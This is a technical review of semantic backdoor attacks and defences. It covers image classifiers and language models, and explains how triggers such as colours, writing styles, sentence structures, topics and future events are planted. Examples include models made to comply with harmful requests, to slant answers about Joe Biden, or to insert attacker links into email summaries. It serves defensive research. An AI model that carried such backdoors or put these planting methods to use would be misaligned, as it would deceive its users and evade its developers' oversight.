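| Poisoned images | Relabelled cars | Added images from outside the task, such as flowers |
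| Number of poisoned images | A few dozen at most | About 2,500 |
| Victim class | Cars | None |
| Networks tested | 4 backdoored, 2 clean | 14 backdoored and 14 clean for each kind of training |
| Accuracy with standard training | 85–89% | About 94% |

SODA is unlikely to have classified all six of the original CIFAR-10 networks correctly by luck. If its true accuracy were 15 out of 28, it would do so only about 2% of the time.

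The kind of backdoor may be part of the reason. To classify green cars as frogs, a network has to connect features of cars to "frog" while still using them to recognise other cars. That could give "frog" the unusual pattern that SODA tests for. A network that learns to classify flowers as ships can develop separate features for flowers, which might affect the weights differently. The lack of a victim class should matter less, because SODA tests for a backdoor before it searches for a victim class.

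Training also seems to affect SODA's score, which rose from 0.07 on the standard networks to 0.64 on the strongly hardened ones, although the dataset and the kind of backdoor were the same. The hardened networks had also trained on a million generated images, so hardening may not explain the whole increase. But a method that compares patterns of weights could easily depend on how the network was trained. Sun and colleagues' networks were less accurate than Berta and colleagues', so the two groups evidently trained them differently.

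SODA's cut-off may cause some of the errors. If the ten correlations in a clean network followed a bell curve, at least one would fall below the cut-off about a fifth of the time. Berta and colleagues report only J for SODA, so it is unclear whether it raised too many false alarms or missed too many backdoors.

They also point out a weakness in looking for one class that differs from the rest. When they planted a backdoor in each of the ten classes, SODA scored 0.14 on standard networks and 0.21 on strongly hardened ones. Ten backdoors move a network further from networks without backdoors, so their own method scored 1.00 on both with every kind of image except random noise.

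The gap between the two sets of results shows that SODA's perfect score does not extend to every semantic backdoor or way of training. Berta and colleagues' networks contained no green-car backdoor, so their results are not evidence that SODA misses it. It is also unclear how well their own method would detect it. Relabelling 30 images probably changes a network much less than adding 2,500, so the backdoored network could be too close to clean ones for their method to detect. Testing both methods on both kinds of backdoor, with the same training recipe, would help settle the question.

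### Pushing classes away from the target

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) presents PGBD, a method that repairs a network without first deciding whether it contains a backdoor. PGBD needs the network's weights and clean images equal to about 5% of the training set. The basic version also needs the target class, which the owner has to guess or estimate.

PGBD works with the network's internal features, the list of numbers f(x) that a late layer computes from an image x. It first finds a prototype for each class, which is roughly the average of its clean images' features. Let P_c be the prototype for class c and P_t the one for the target class. The direction from class c to the target is

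V_c = P_t − P_c.

The method assumes that a trigger moves an image's features roughly in this direction, and A and colleagues found that this was so in the last layers of a backdoored network. During further training on clean images, PGBD adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

L = L_class + λ · cos(f(x) − P_c, V_c).

The cosine is positive if the image lies on the target's side of its own prototype and negative if it lies on the other side. For example, suppose P_c is at (0, 0) and P_t is at (10, 0). An image at (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.95, so training pushes it back, while one at (−1, 3) has a cosine of −0.32. The number λ, usually 10, sets the strength of the penalty.

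This penalty does not depend on the trigger's size, shape or position. It also treats each class separately, so in principle it could weaken a backdoor that affects only cars.

A and colleagues tested PGBD on photographs of celebrities. They trained networks to recognise ten people and to misidentify anyone who wore the trigger. The sunglasses were real, the tattoos came from one Snapchat filter, and the masks came from four. The table gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets. FT-SAM is an earlier repair method that looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly.

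| Trigger | Before repair | PGBD | FT-SAM | Ordinary further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 86% (93%) | 5% (72%) | 26% (89%) | 74% (98%) |
| Tattoo | 72% (78%) | 2% (87%) | 9% (92%) | 32% (92%) |
| Mask | 100% (69%) | 3% (63%) | 48% (76%) | 21% (73%) |

PGBD reduced the success rates of all three backdoors to 5% or less, but it also lowered the sunglasses network's accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Ordinary training on clean images raised the same network's accuracy to 98%, so PGBD's penalty probably caused the drop.

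The researchers combine the two results into one score, the average of the share of accuracy kept and the share of the attack's success removed. For sunglasses, PGBD scores 0.86 and FT-SAM 0.83. Someone who uses face recognition to unlock doors might prefer PGBD because the attack succeeds less often, while someone who sorts holiday photographs would probably prefer FT-SAM for its accuracy.

They also adjusted PGBD's settings for each of these triggers, using a stronger penalty of 25 for sunglasses. An owner who did not know the trigger could not tune the defence this way.

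PGBD also needs to know the backdoor's target class. A and colleagues suggest finding it with Neural Cleanse and consider its results reliable. But in the tests by Sun and colleagues, Neural Cleanse did not identify the right target in any of 14 networks with semantic backdoors. With the wrong target, PGBD would push images away from a harmless class.

A second version of PGBD avoids this problem by treating each class as the target in turn. It reduced the success rate to 2% for sunglasses and 4% for tattoos, with accuracies of 63% and 74%. For masks, the reported success rate of 0.4% and accuracy of 54% are identical to the figures for an unrelated CIFAR-100 attack, so one pair is probably a copying mistake. A third version, which uses a trigger reconstructed by trigger inversion, left the mask backdoor with a success rate of 57%.

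A and colleagues call PGBD the first defence against semantic attacks, although SODA appeared in 2024. They compared PGBD with five other repair methods but not with SODA.

### Training two networks to separate the trigger from the task

Owners who train their own models could try to prevent the backdoor from forming. Abbasi and colleagues' survey lists two such methods as defences against semantic triggers, but the original experiments give only limited evidence that they work against these triggers.

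The first method, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, needs no clean data, only control over training. It treats the attack as a confounder, a hidden common cause of two things. An attacker who pastes a sticker onto an image and changes its label affects both, which creates a false link between them. The method tries to put that link into one network and keep it out of another:

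1. Train a first network on the poisoned data for only about five passes. Networks usually learn the link between a sticker and a label faster than they learn the ordinary task.
2. Freeze the first network and train a second one from scratch. Give each example a weight of w = L_B/(L_B + L_C), where L_B and L_C are the first and second networks' losses on it.
3. Penalise the second network for using features that carry the same information as the first network's.
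4. Discard the first network.

Suppose the first network's loss on an image with a sticker is 0.01 and the second network's is 1. The weight is about 0.01, so the image has almost no effect on the second network's training. If the losses on a clean image are 1.5 and 1, the weight is 0.6.

On CIFAR-10, this cut the average success rate of six attacks from nearly 100% to 1.6%. The resulting networks were 87% accurate, compared with 89% for networks trained normally on clean data. Training took 11% to 17% longer.

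All six attacks used artificial changes, such as patches, blended patterns and slight warping. The method probably wouldn't work as well on green cars. Zhang and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 1% to 50%, whereas 30 green cars are 0.06% of CIFAR-10's training images. After five passes, the first network might well still classify them as cars. If its loss on a green car labelled "frog" were 4 and the second network's were 1, the weight would be 0.8, and the method would train the second network more heavily on the false label.

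The causal argument does not fit relabelling well either. An attacker who relabels green cars leaves the images unchanged and uses the cars' colour to choose which labels to change. The attack is therefore a step between the image and the label, not a common cause of both.

### Checking captions against pictures

The second method, *Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024), applies to models that learn to match pictures with text from large collections of captioned images. It uses a language model to list what a picture should contain if its caption is true. For a caption about a dog, the list might include paws, sharp nails and fur. The method generates 25 such features and keeps the five that best match the picture.

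Training then also teaches the model to find the regions of a picture that match the features and to attend to each region in proportion to how well it matches. Pictures that match their features poorly count for less in training. A sticker matches nothing on a list of a dog's features, so the model should learn to ignore it.

In tests on two collections of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr30k, this reduced the success rate of a patch trigger from over 90% to less than 1%. The success rates of two nearly invisible triggers fell from 100% to 0%.

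Another experiment comes closer to testing a semantic trigger. The attacker left photographs of dogs unaltered but gave them captions about boats, so that the model would later match other dog photographs with boat captions. Without the defence, a boat caption appeared among the ten best matches for 82% of dog photographs in both collections, compared with 2.5% with Semantic Shield. The defence usually lowered ordinary retrieval performance by less than four points, but when the attacker targeted two classes on Flickr30k, it lowered the model's success rate at finding the right caption from 68% to 62%.

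This attack changes no pixels, but it affects dogs in general, so an owner who tried the model on a few dogs would notice the problem. A backdoor limited to a rare kind of dog would be much harder to find. Abbasi and colleagues credit methods of this kind with "strong robustness against semantic triggers", but the dog experiment is the only evidence in the paper that comes close to supporting this claim.

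Semantic Shield might work on a picture of a green car with a caption about a frog. A list of features for "frog" could include webbed feet and bulging eyes, which the picture lacks, so the example would count for less. But the list could also include green skin, and the model would then attend to the feature used as the trigger.

The method would probably be less useful when the false caption is plausible. If a photograph of one person in sunglasses is captioned with another person's name, a language model is unlikely to know which facial features should differ. Ishmam and Thomas also expect difficulties with charts and abstract text, and they do not rule out that an attacker could mislead the language model through the caption.

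### What each defence needs

None of the five defences requires the owner to guess the trigger. They differ mainly in who could use them.

| Defence | Access to the model | Clean data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Weights | About 5% of the training set | One unusual target class and, for repair, one victim class |
| Comparison with honest copies | Class scores, and weights for adversarial or inverted images | The whole training set | The training recipe and enough computing for 28 reference networks |
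| PGBD | Weights | About 5% of the training set | The target class, or time to try every class |
| Training two networks | Control over training | None | A trigger that networks learn faster than the ordinary task |
| Semantic Shield | Control over training | None | Captions or class names, a language model, and pictures that contradict their false captions |

Someone who downloads a model usually has neither its training data nor the details of how it was trained, so of these defences they can use only SODA and PGBD. SODA's output shows whether it has found a backdoor and which classes are involved, but it has performed poorly on networks from outside its designers' group. PGBD provides no such information, so an owner who applied it to a clean model might lose accuracy with no benefit.

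## What changes when the trigger is a topic, a style or a fact in a language model?

A trigger for a language model can be the subject of a question, the style of an email or a fact that the text implies. Certificates for text cover changes to a limited number of words. Two sentences about the same subject may have no words in common, so these certificates do not cover such triggers, much as norm balls around images do not cover a trigger such as green cars. Language models also write answers instead of choosing labels, which makes it hard to measure whether an attack or a defence has worked when a backdoor only makes the answers unfair.

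### How far apart are two sentences?

Text has no pixel values to subtract, so researchers measure changes in other ways:

- **Words replaced** is the number of positions at which two texts of the same length differ. It is the textual version of L0.
- **Edit distance** is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The Damerau–Levenshtein version also counts a swap of two neighbours as a single edit.
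- **Embedding distance** compares the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words. Words that appear in similar sentences have similar lists, so a certificate might let "staff" replace "employees".

Suppose the trigger is any question about OpenAI. "Does OpenAI treat its employees well?" and "How good is the company behind ChatGPT to the people who work there?" mean the same thing but share no words, so turning the first into the second takes 13 word edits (six substitutions and seven insertions). "Does Toyota treat its employees well?" is only one edit from the first question, though it isn't about OpenAI. An edit-distance ball around the first question therefore includes the Toyota question at a radius of 1, but it doesn't include the paraphrase until the radius is 13, when it also includes every other sentence of up to 13 words.

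Word embeddings may not help. The names of rival companies appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings may be close together. A norm ball around the embedding of "OpenAI" might therefore include a rival's name but exclude "the company behind ChatGPT", which refers to OpenAI.

Small edits can also change the meaning a great deal. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared film reviews before and after small changes, using a similarity score that is 1 when a model represents both versions identically. Adding a negation such as "not" took 3.3 characters on average and lowered the similarity to 0.68. Changing words of degree, such as "slightly" to "extremely", took 8.0 characters but lowered it only to 0.83.

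A question about OpenAI activates the backdoor without any editing, just as a photograph of a green car does. A certificate around the question can therefore guarantee only that the answer stays slanted.

### Sentence structure and style

In 2021, Qi and colleagues introduced backdoors triggered by sentence structure and by writing style. A syntactic trigger is a grammatical template, such as a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a main clause. A style trigger is a way of writing, such as the style of the Bible or Shakespeare.

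Style and sentence-structure triggers still work on recent models. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones so that it would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The model complied with 92.9% of requests in Shakespearean style, 77.8% of those with a chosen sentence structure and 83.8% of those containing a random string of letters. Without a trigger, it complied with 2% to 5%.

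The chosen structure was a direct question that opens with a word such as "how" or "why". Many people phrase requests this way, so the backdoor would often activate by accident. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same attack also raised compliance to 23% on requests that the researchers counted as trigger-free.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies a more practical setting, in which a company summarises incoming mail with a language model that was backdoored by its supplier. When the attacker sends an email containing a passage in the chosen style, the model adds the attacker's text, such as a web link, to its summary. The researchers used a language model to rewrite ordinary text in six styles: Bible, poetry, Shakespeare, informal, legal and step-by-step.

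When the backdoor was an instruction hidden in the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployed model receives), Biblical style triggered it 90.0% of the time on GPT-4. When the researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning instead, the style worked at least 97.0% of the time in every model they evaluated, even on tasks not used to plant it. The false positive rate was at most 2.5%. The styles also got past a filter that looks for improbable wording.

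Legal and informal styles are common in business mail, so an attacker who wants control would do better with the Bible or Shakespeare.

Changing a question's style can preserve its meaning but still require a large edit. One of Wei and colleagues' examples is a question about which data structure can represent a relationship between entities in a database. In the Biblical version, the structure "shall be fashioned to portray the bond betwixt two or more entities". Turning the 20-word original into this version takes 13 word edits, or 65% of the original's length.

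### A topic as the trigger

Yan and colleagues designed Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), the best-known attack with a topic trigger. The attacker chooses a topic, such as Joe Biden, and an instruction, such as to describe him negatively. Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary question about Biden with an answer that a capable model wrote while following the instruction. The instruction does not appear in the training data, but the trained model answers every question about Biden as if the instruction were attached.

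*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) compared topic triggers with fixed words in more than 1,000 evaluations. It calls the fixed words "syntactic" triggers, although they don't depend on sentence structure. The attacker is the company that builds the model, so it can poison any share of the training data, from 5% to all of it. The model was Llama-2-7b-chat, and the topics were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, graded how negative each answer was, and the researchers rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1.

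The clean model had an average score of 0.13. VPI raised this to between 0.37 and 0.48, depending on whether the poisoned answers were entirely slanted or began with an ordinary reply. Two attacks triggered by fixed words reached 0.17 to 0.22. Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better at producing negative answers.

The source of the poisoned answers may matter more than the kind of trigger. Das and colleagues also planted topic triggers by ordinary fine-tuning, using answers derived from Llama-2 itself, and the average score was 0.21, the same as for fixed words. VPI's training answers came from GPT-4, a much more capable model, and the researchers suggest that this explains VPI's advantage.

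The fine-tuned attack also depended heavily on how much of the data was poisoned. With 5% to 50% poisoned, negativity stayed between 0.11 and 0.17, barely different from the clean model's. With all of it poisoned, negativity rose to about 0.25 for abortion, 0.45 for Biden and 0.57 for OpenAI.

A topic can be common and still stay hidden as a trigger, because a standard test of a language model may contain no questions about it, whereas a semantic trigger in an image classifier has to be rare. The VPI models and the clean model each answered 46% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. To find the backdoor, an owner would have to ask about Biden and then decide whether the answer was unfair.

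### Scoring a slant

Wei and colleagues could check whether an answer contained the attacker's text, but there is no such test for a slant. An average negativity of 0.48 could mean that every answer was moderately critical, or that half were extremely critical and the rest were normal.

The highest average in the main experiments, 0.61, came from a model that Das and colleagues trained to prefer negative answers about Biden over its original ones. The model scored 21% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its negative answers may have been part of a general breakdown rather than a successful backdoor.

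The negativity scores also come only from prompts about the chosen topic, so they would not show whether a model had become negative about everything. A multiple-choice test would not show this either. The gap matters most for models trained entirely on poisoned data, whose fine-tuning included no ordinary answers on other subjects.

Positive slants are even harder to score. Das and colleagues report that backdoors meant to make answers more favourable hardly worked, since the lowest negativity score was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the clean model. But they told the grader that 0 meant "no negativity (positive, or supportive)", so a neutral answer and a glowing one could both score 0. Their own explanation, which may also be right, is that the clean model assigned lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones, which would make the positive answers harder to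 learn.

Yes-or-no grading can also mislead. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, asked GPT-4o whether a model had refused a request without a valid reason. When they rewrote prompts to fit a sentence template, GPT-4o judged that a Llama2-7B model trained on clean data had done so 33% of the time. With three other triggers, the rate for the same model was 1% to 6%. The rewriting may be responsible. In their example, a question about a car's average speed becomes a statement with no question in it, and a model might reasonably decline to answer.

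Iwahana and colleagues searched answers to harmful requests for words typical of a refusal and counted every answer without them as a successful attack. This method is consistent and takes few resources, but it scores a useless answer the same as a dangerous one.

### Facts that the text does not state

A trigger can also depend on what the model learned in training. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after their training cutoff. No particular word marks such a headline, so the model has to detect that the event is unfamiliar. Developers mostly test models on past events, so an attacker might choose this trigger to keep the backdoor inactive until after release.

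Price and colleagues found that further training on helpful, harmless and honest answers removed these backdoors more easily than backdoors with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. These backdoors may be easier to remove because they depend on the model's uncertain sense of the date rather than on a fixed phrase.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues planted a backdoor without including its trigger or the resulting behaviour in the training data. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film of that series. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. It had combined its training with its existing knowledge of the films.

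Someone who inspected that training data for a suspicious trigger would find nothing, because every example shows good behaviour. There is also no added pattern whose size a certificate could measure.

### Certificates for changes to words

TextGuard, which Pei and colleagues published in 2023, adapts the idea of splitting the data and taking a vote. It splits the sentences themselves:

1. Assign every word in the vocabulary to one of several groups with a hash function.
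2. Split each training sentence into fragments, one for each group, and give each fragment the sentence's label.
3. Train one classifier on each group's fragments.
4. Split the test sentence in the same way and let the classifiers vote.

A trigger made of a few added words can reach at most as many groups as it has different words. If 20 classifiers vote 15 to 5, a four-word trigger could at worst change the vote to 11 to 9, so the answer stays the same.

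A topic or style can involve dozens of different words, so those words may end up in every group. An attacker can also take an unaltered review of a Western and change its label from positive to negative. Every fragment of the review then carries the false label, which leaves no unaffected majority in the vote.

Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing (FRS), the method of He and colleagues, is meant for people who download a model that may already contain a backdoor. It measures the trigger by the share of tokens that an attacker edits:

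1. Fine-tune the model on clean data while adding random noise to the ten layers nearest the output, then make 20 noisy copies of it.
2. Search the input for passages where small edits change the prediction most, since these may contain a trigger.
3. Edit the input at random, mostly in those passages, and let the copies vote on the results.

Let p be a lower bound on the probability of the leading class, t the number of tokens in the trigger, and ω the probability that the method randomizes any one of them. The answer is certified if

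p − (1 − ωᵗ) > 0.5.

The term in brackets is the chance that part of the trigger survives. If all 20 copies agree, p is about 0.86 at the 95% confidence level. The certificate then covers four tokens with ω = 0.9 and 44 with ω = 0.99. To cover a long trigger, the method must therefore randomize nearly every token. If the trigger is the style of the whole text, this would leave little for the model to classify.

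The proof also assumes that the smoothed model gives the same answer on unaltered text as a model with no backdoor. This is reasonable when the trigger is a strange word that only an attacker would add. But when the trigger is a topic, unaltered text can already contain it, and the assumption is false for that text.

He et al. tested certificates on film reviews (SST-2), offensive posts (OffensEval) and news stories (AG's News). The table gives certified accuracy, including their own measurements of TextGuard.

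| Share of tokens edited | FRS: reviews | FRS: posts | FRS: news | TextGuard: reviews | TextGuard: posts | TextGuard: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 81% | 75% | 72% | 76% | 70% |
| 30% | 67% | 71% | 64% | 58% | 62% | 57% |
| 50% | 54% | 58% | 51% | 41% | 47% | 42% |

Some of these figures conflict with others that He and colleagues report in the same paper. They give the largest radius FRS reached as 48.6% of the tokens for any film review and 42.4% for any news story. If those maximums are correct, certified accuracy at a radius of 50% should be zero on both datasets. TextGuard's figures conflict in the same way on all three datasets.

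The largest reported radius, 53.8% on the offensive posts, would not cover the Biblical version of the database question, which differs from the original by 65%.

Certifying such large changes would make a classifier ignore real changes of meaning, as with large norm balls around images. In one of He and colleagues' examples, this happens after a single word is added. They treat "The movie is not worth watching" as an attacked version of "The movie is worth watching". After the defence, the model classifies the attacked sentence as positive, which they count as a success.

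The practical test closest to a semantic trigger used sentence structure as the trigger. FRS cut the attack success rate from 91.2% to 42.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean reviews from 91.7% to 84.9%. TextGuard left the success rate at 47.5%. FRS was more effective against one attack that used rare words, cutting the success rate from 87.2% to 18.6%.

Certificates that limit the number of poisoned examples avoid the problem of measuring text, but they do not help someone who downloads a finished model.

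### Two repairs for slanted models

Das and colleagues tried to repair their models with two existing methods. CROW fine-tunes a model so that its internal activity changes smoothly from layer to layer, because triggers tend to cause sudden jumps. CleanGen runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen uses the trusted model's choice.

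The table shows average negativity for the backdoors meant to produce negative answers. Where there are two figures, one is for entirely slanted answers and the other is for answers that began with an ordinary reply.

| Attack | Trigger | Before repair | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.13 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
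| CBA | Several fixed words | 0.17–0.21 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.13–0.14 | 40% |
| EmbedX | Fixed words | 0.21–0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 38% |
| VPI | Topic | 0.37–0.48 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.13–0.14 | 33–40% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.14 | 32% |
| Preference training | Topic | 0.26–0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13–0.14 | 29% |

CROW had almost no effect on VPI's overall average, but its effect differed widely between topics. When the slanted answers began with an ordinary reply, the average fell from 0.49 to 0.21 for abortion but rose from 0.49 to 0.58 for Biden. CROW did remove the topic backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning. It also lowered every group's MMLU score, which had been 46% for the clean model.

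CleanGen brought every attack back to about the clean model's level and hardly affected MMLU scores. However, its trusted model was the clean original of the backdoored one. Someone who has the clean original could use it instead, unless the suspect model has learned something useful that the original lacks. Running both models also doubles the memory required.

### Merging in a clean model

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, dilute the backdoor instead. Their defender has sent a base model and training data to an outside company, suspects the model that comes back, and can afford to train on only a little of the data:

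1. Fine-tune a copy of the original base model on about 10% of the clean data.
2. Merge it with the suspect model by blending each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other.
3. When the merged model is in use, add short dictionary definitions of the prompt's main words, to draw attention away from the trigger.

For example, if a weight is 0.8 in the suspect model and 0.2 in the clean one, simple averaging gives 0.5. Lethe normally uses a formula that follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but simple averaging had the same overall score in tests on Llama-2. Merging provides most of the defense against backdoors in classifiers, where the definitions alone left attack success rates high.

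Lethe is one of the few repairs that researchers have tested on topic triggers. The table gives the success rates of two such attacks. In DTBA, the trigger is a scenario in a multi-turn conversation, such as a discussion of robbery or drugs.

| Attack and model | Before repair | Lethe | Further training on clean data | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI, GPT2-XL | 28% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| VPI, Llama-2 | 43% | 3% | 3% | 3.5% |
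| VPI, DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 55% | 4% | 18% | 7% |
| DTBA, GPT2-XL | 65% | 9.5% | 22% | 52% |
| DTBA, Llama-2 | 38% | 8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| DTBA, DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 75% | 16% | 55% | 11% |

Lethe worked well in all six cases, but on two of the three VPI models ordinary further training did equally well. Lethe's advantage was clearer against DTBA, although on DeepSeek-R1 the attack succeeded less often with CleanGen. There were only 100 test conversations, so differences of a few points mean little. None of the eight attacks that Chen and colleagues used had a style or syntactic trigger.

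### Planting a second backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues remove an unknown backdoor by planting one of their own. They first compared how different triggers change a model's internal activity. For a trigger t, let h(x) be the activity at one layer for a prompt x, and let g(x, t) be the same prompt with the trigger. The average of

h(g(x, t)) − h(x)

over many prompts gives the direction in which the trigger pushes the model. In the middle and later layers, two backdoors of the same type, such as two styles, pushed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Even fixed words and styles had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. All of these backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, so they may share whatever mechanism turns off its refusals.

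The repair trains the model to comply with harmful requests that contain a known dummy trigger, then trains it to refuse the same requests. The second step should also weaken any hidden backdoor that relies on the same mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, the repair cut the backdoor's success rate from 92.9% to 7.1% for Shakespearean style and from 77.8% to 2.0% for sentence structure. CROW left these rates at 90.9% and 76.8%. Results were similar in Qwen and Mistral models, though Mistral's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

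The defender has to know what the hidden backdoor does. When the dummy backdoor made a model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove a hidden backdoor for harmful requests. This limitation is serious for backdoors that slant answers, because an owner who suspects one may not know which topic it affects or which way it slants the answers. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different aims, which would take more training and might make the model less useful.

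Kim and Lee's method, defensive poisoning, does not require this knowledge, but the defender must control the original training. They add four meaningless triggers to the training data, each paired with a string of random words, and use each one in 1% of the examples. The model should learn these triggers alongside any hidden backdoor and represent both similarly. The defender then trains the model on 128 clean examples, with and without the defensive triggers, to answer normally in both cases.

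They tested this on backdoors that make a model rude, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The next table compares the methods by trigger type and includes each study's baseline, ordinary further training. Kim and Lee's style trigger is the style of text rewritten by GPT-4o.

| Study and repair | Fixed words | Syntax | Style | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: merging | 32% → 0% | Not tested | Not tested | 43% → 3% |
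| Chen and colleagues: further training | 32% → 1% | Not tested | Not tested | 43% → 3% |
| Iwahana and colleagues: dummy backdoor | 84% → 1% | 78% → 2% | 93% → 7% | Not tested |
| Iwahana and colleagues: further training | 84% → 58% | 78% → 24% | 93% → 88% | Not tested |
| Kim and Lee: defensive poisoning | 84% → 1% | 96% → 0% | 84% → 0% | Not tested |
| Kim and Lee: further training | 84% → 80% | 96% → 95% | 84% → 2% | Not tested |

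These figures are for Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the topic column refers to VPI. Both methods that plant extra backdoors worked on every kind of trigger their designers tried. In Kim and Lee's experiment, defensive poisoning changed the backdoored model's ability to follow instructions by no more than about four percentage points, except under the GPT-4o style attack, where that ability improved by nine points.

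The baseline results differ on which triggers are hard to remove. In one study, further training greatly weakened the syntactic trigger but had almost no effect on the Shakespearean style trigger. In the other, it removed the GPT-4o style trigger but had almost no effect on the syntactic one. The two studies used different styles, templates, attack goals and training data, so neither supports a general ranking of triggers.

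The two groups' results also seem to conflict on whether a planted backdoor must produce the same kind of behaviour as the hidden one. Kim and Lee's defensive triggers produced random words, yet removing those triggers also removed rudeness and unjustified refusals. One possible reason is that their model learned both kinds of backdoor in the same training run, with far more poisoned data. Neither group tried its method on a topic trigger, where the hidden behaviour might be only a consistently unfavourable account of one politician.

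## Can a semantic backdoor be told apart from an ordinary learned feature?

No one can distinguish a semantic backdoor from an ordinary learned feature using only the training data or the finished model, because a poisoned dataset can be identical to a clean one. A defender needs other information, such as where the data came from or which features should affect the label.

### Two identical datasets

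Suppose two cities each train a model to sort photographs of cars into hire cars and private cars. In City A, a hire company paints its cars green, and the 30 green cars in the training set are correctly labelled as hire cars. In City B, the 30 green cars belong to private owners, and an attacker has relabelled them as hire cars. The photographs and labels could be identical in both cities. If the cities also use the same code and random seed, they get the same model, which classifies green cars as hire cars. This learned association is a backdoor in City B, even though it reflects a useful fact about the world in City A.

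A detector that examines the dataset or the model receives the same input in both cities, so it reports a backdoor with the same probability q in each. It misses the backdoor in City B with probability 1 − q and raises a false alarm in City A with probability q. The average error rate is ((1 − q) + q)/2 = 50% for any q.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that triggers in general cannot be told apart from ordinary features without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the model's prediction towards "cat". Unaltered photographs of cats in hats could have had the same effect. Some triggers work without any tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can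 make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a prediction of "deer" more likely.

The argument has three premises:

- The defender sees only the dataset, or the model that came from it.
- As far as the defender knows, either history could be true.
- The right response depends on which history is true.

A successful defence has to reject at least one of them.

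Knowing what clean data look like does not always help. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a detector that has the whole training set and complete knowledge of the clean distribution, meaning the probability of every possible clean example. They prove that no such detector can work against every attack unless the number of possible examples is very small. For a large number |X| of possible examples, an average error rate of α requires a training set of at least about

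√(β|X| ln(1/(2α))),

where β is the amount by which clean and poisoned data may overlap. CIFAR-10 images can take 256³⁰⁷² different forms. With an overlap of 1%, even an error rate of 25% would require about 10³⁶⁹⁸ images.

If clean and poisoned data never overlap, β is zero and the obstacle disappears. If the owner in City B knew for certain that no local hire car was green, a single green car labelled "hire car" would prove that something was wrong. The hat attack is harder to detect because a correctly labelled cat in a hat could also appear in clean data.

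### Is the backdoor the strongest feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues reject the second premise by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. This rules out honest datasets that contain an equally strong feature. Let g(k) be a model's average output on images with some feature after training on k other images that have it. The output here is the margin by which the model prefers the label in the dataset, right or wrong. The strength of the feature is

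s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more training image. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed a great deal, whereas one more picture with grass in it makes little difference.

The reasoning behind the assumption is that a backdoor must raise g from a low value to a high one. A model trained without the poisoned images should not give the attacker's label, but one trained with all of them should, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If an ordinary feature were even stronger, an attacker could use it as the trigger instead.

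To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output on an image from which images the network was trained on. The formula's weights estimate how much each training image supports the label of every other image. Poisoned images should support one another strongly, so the method searches for groups with high mutual support. It repeats the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and usually removes the 10% of training images that appear most often.

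In eight tests with artificial triggers, the backdoored networks correctly classified between 11% and 76% of images with the trigger. After the removal and retraining, they correctly classified 83% to 85%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older method, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help a model on clean ones, did slightly better in six tests but much worse in one.

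In one test, where 5% of the images were poisoned, the assumption failed at first. A random half of the data already contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% of the data fixed this. But the researchers found the problem by checking their measurements against the known list of poisoned images, which a real defender would not have.

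A rare semantic trigger could well be strong by this definition. Suppose 30 relabelled green cars raise the margin for "frog" on a new green car from −8 to +4. The average gain is 12/30 = 0.4 per image. If 750 images with a sticker were needed for the same rise, the average gain would be 0.016 per image.

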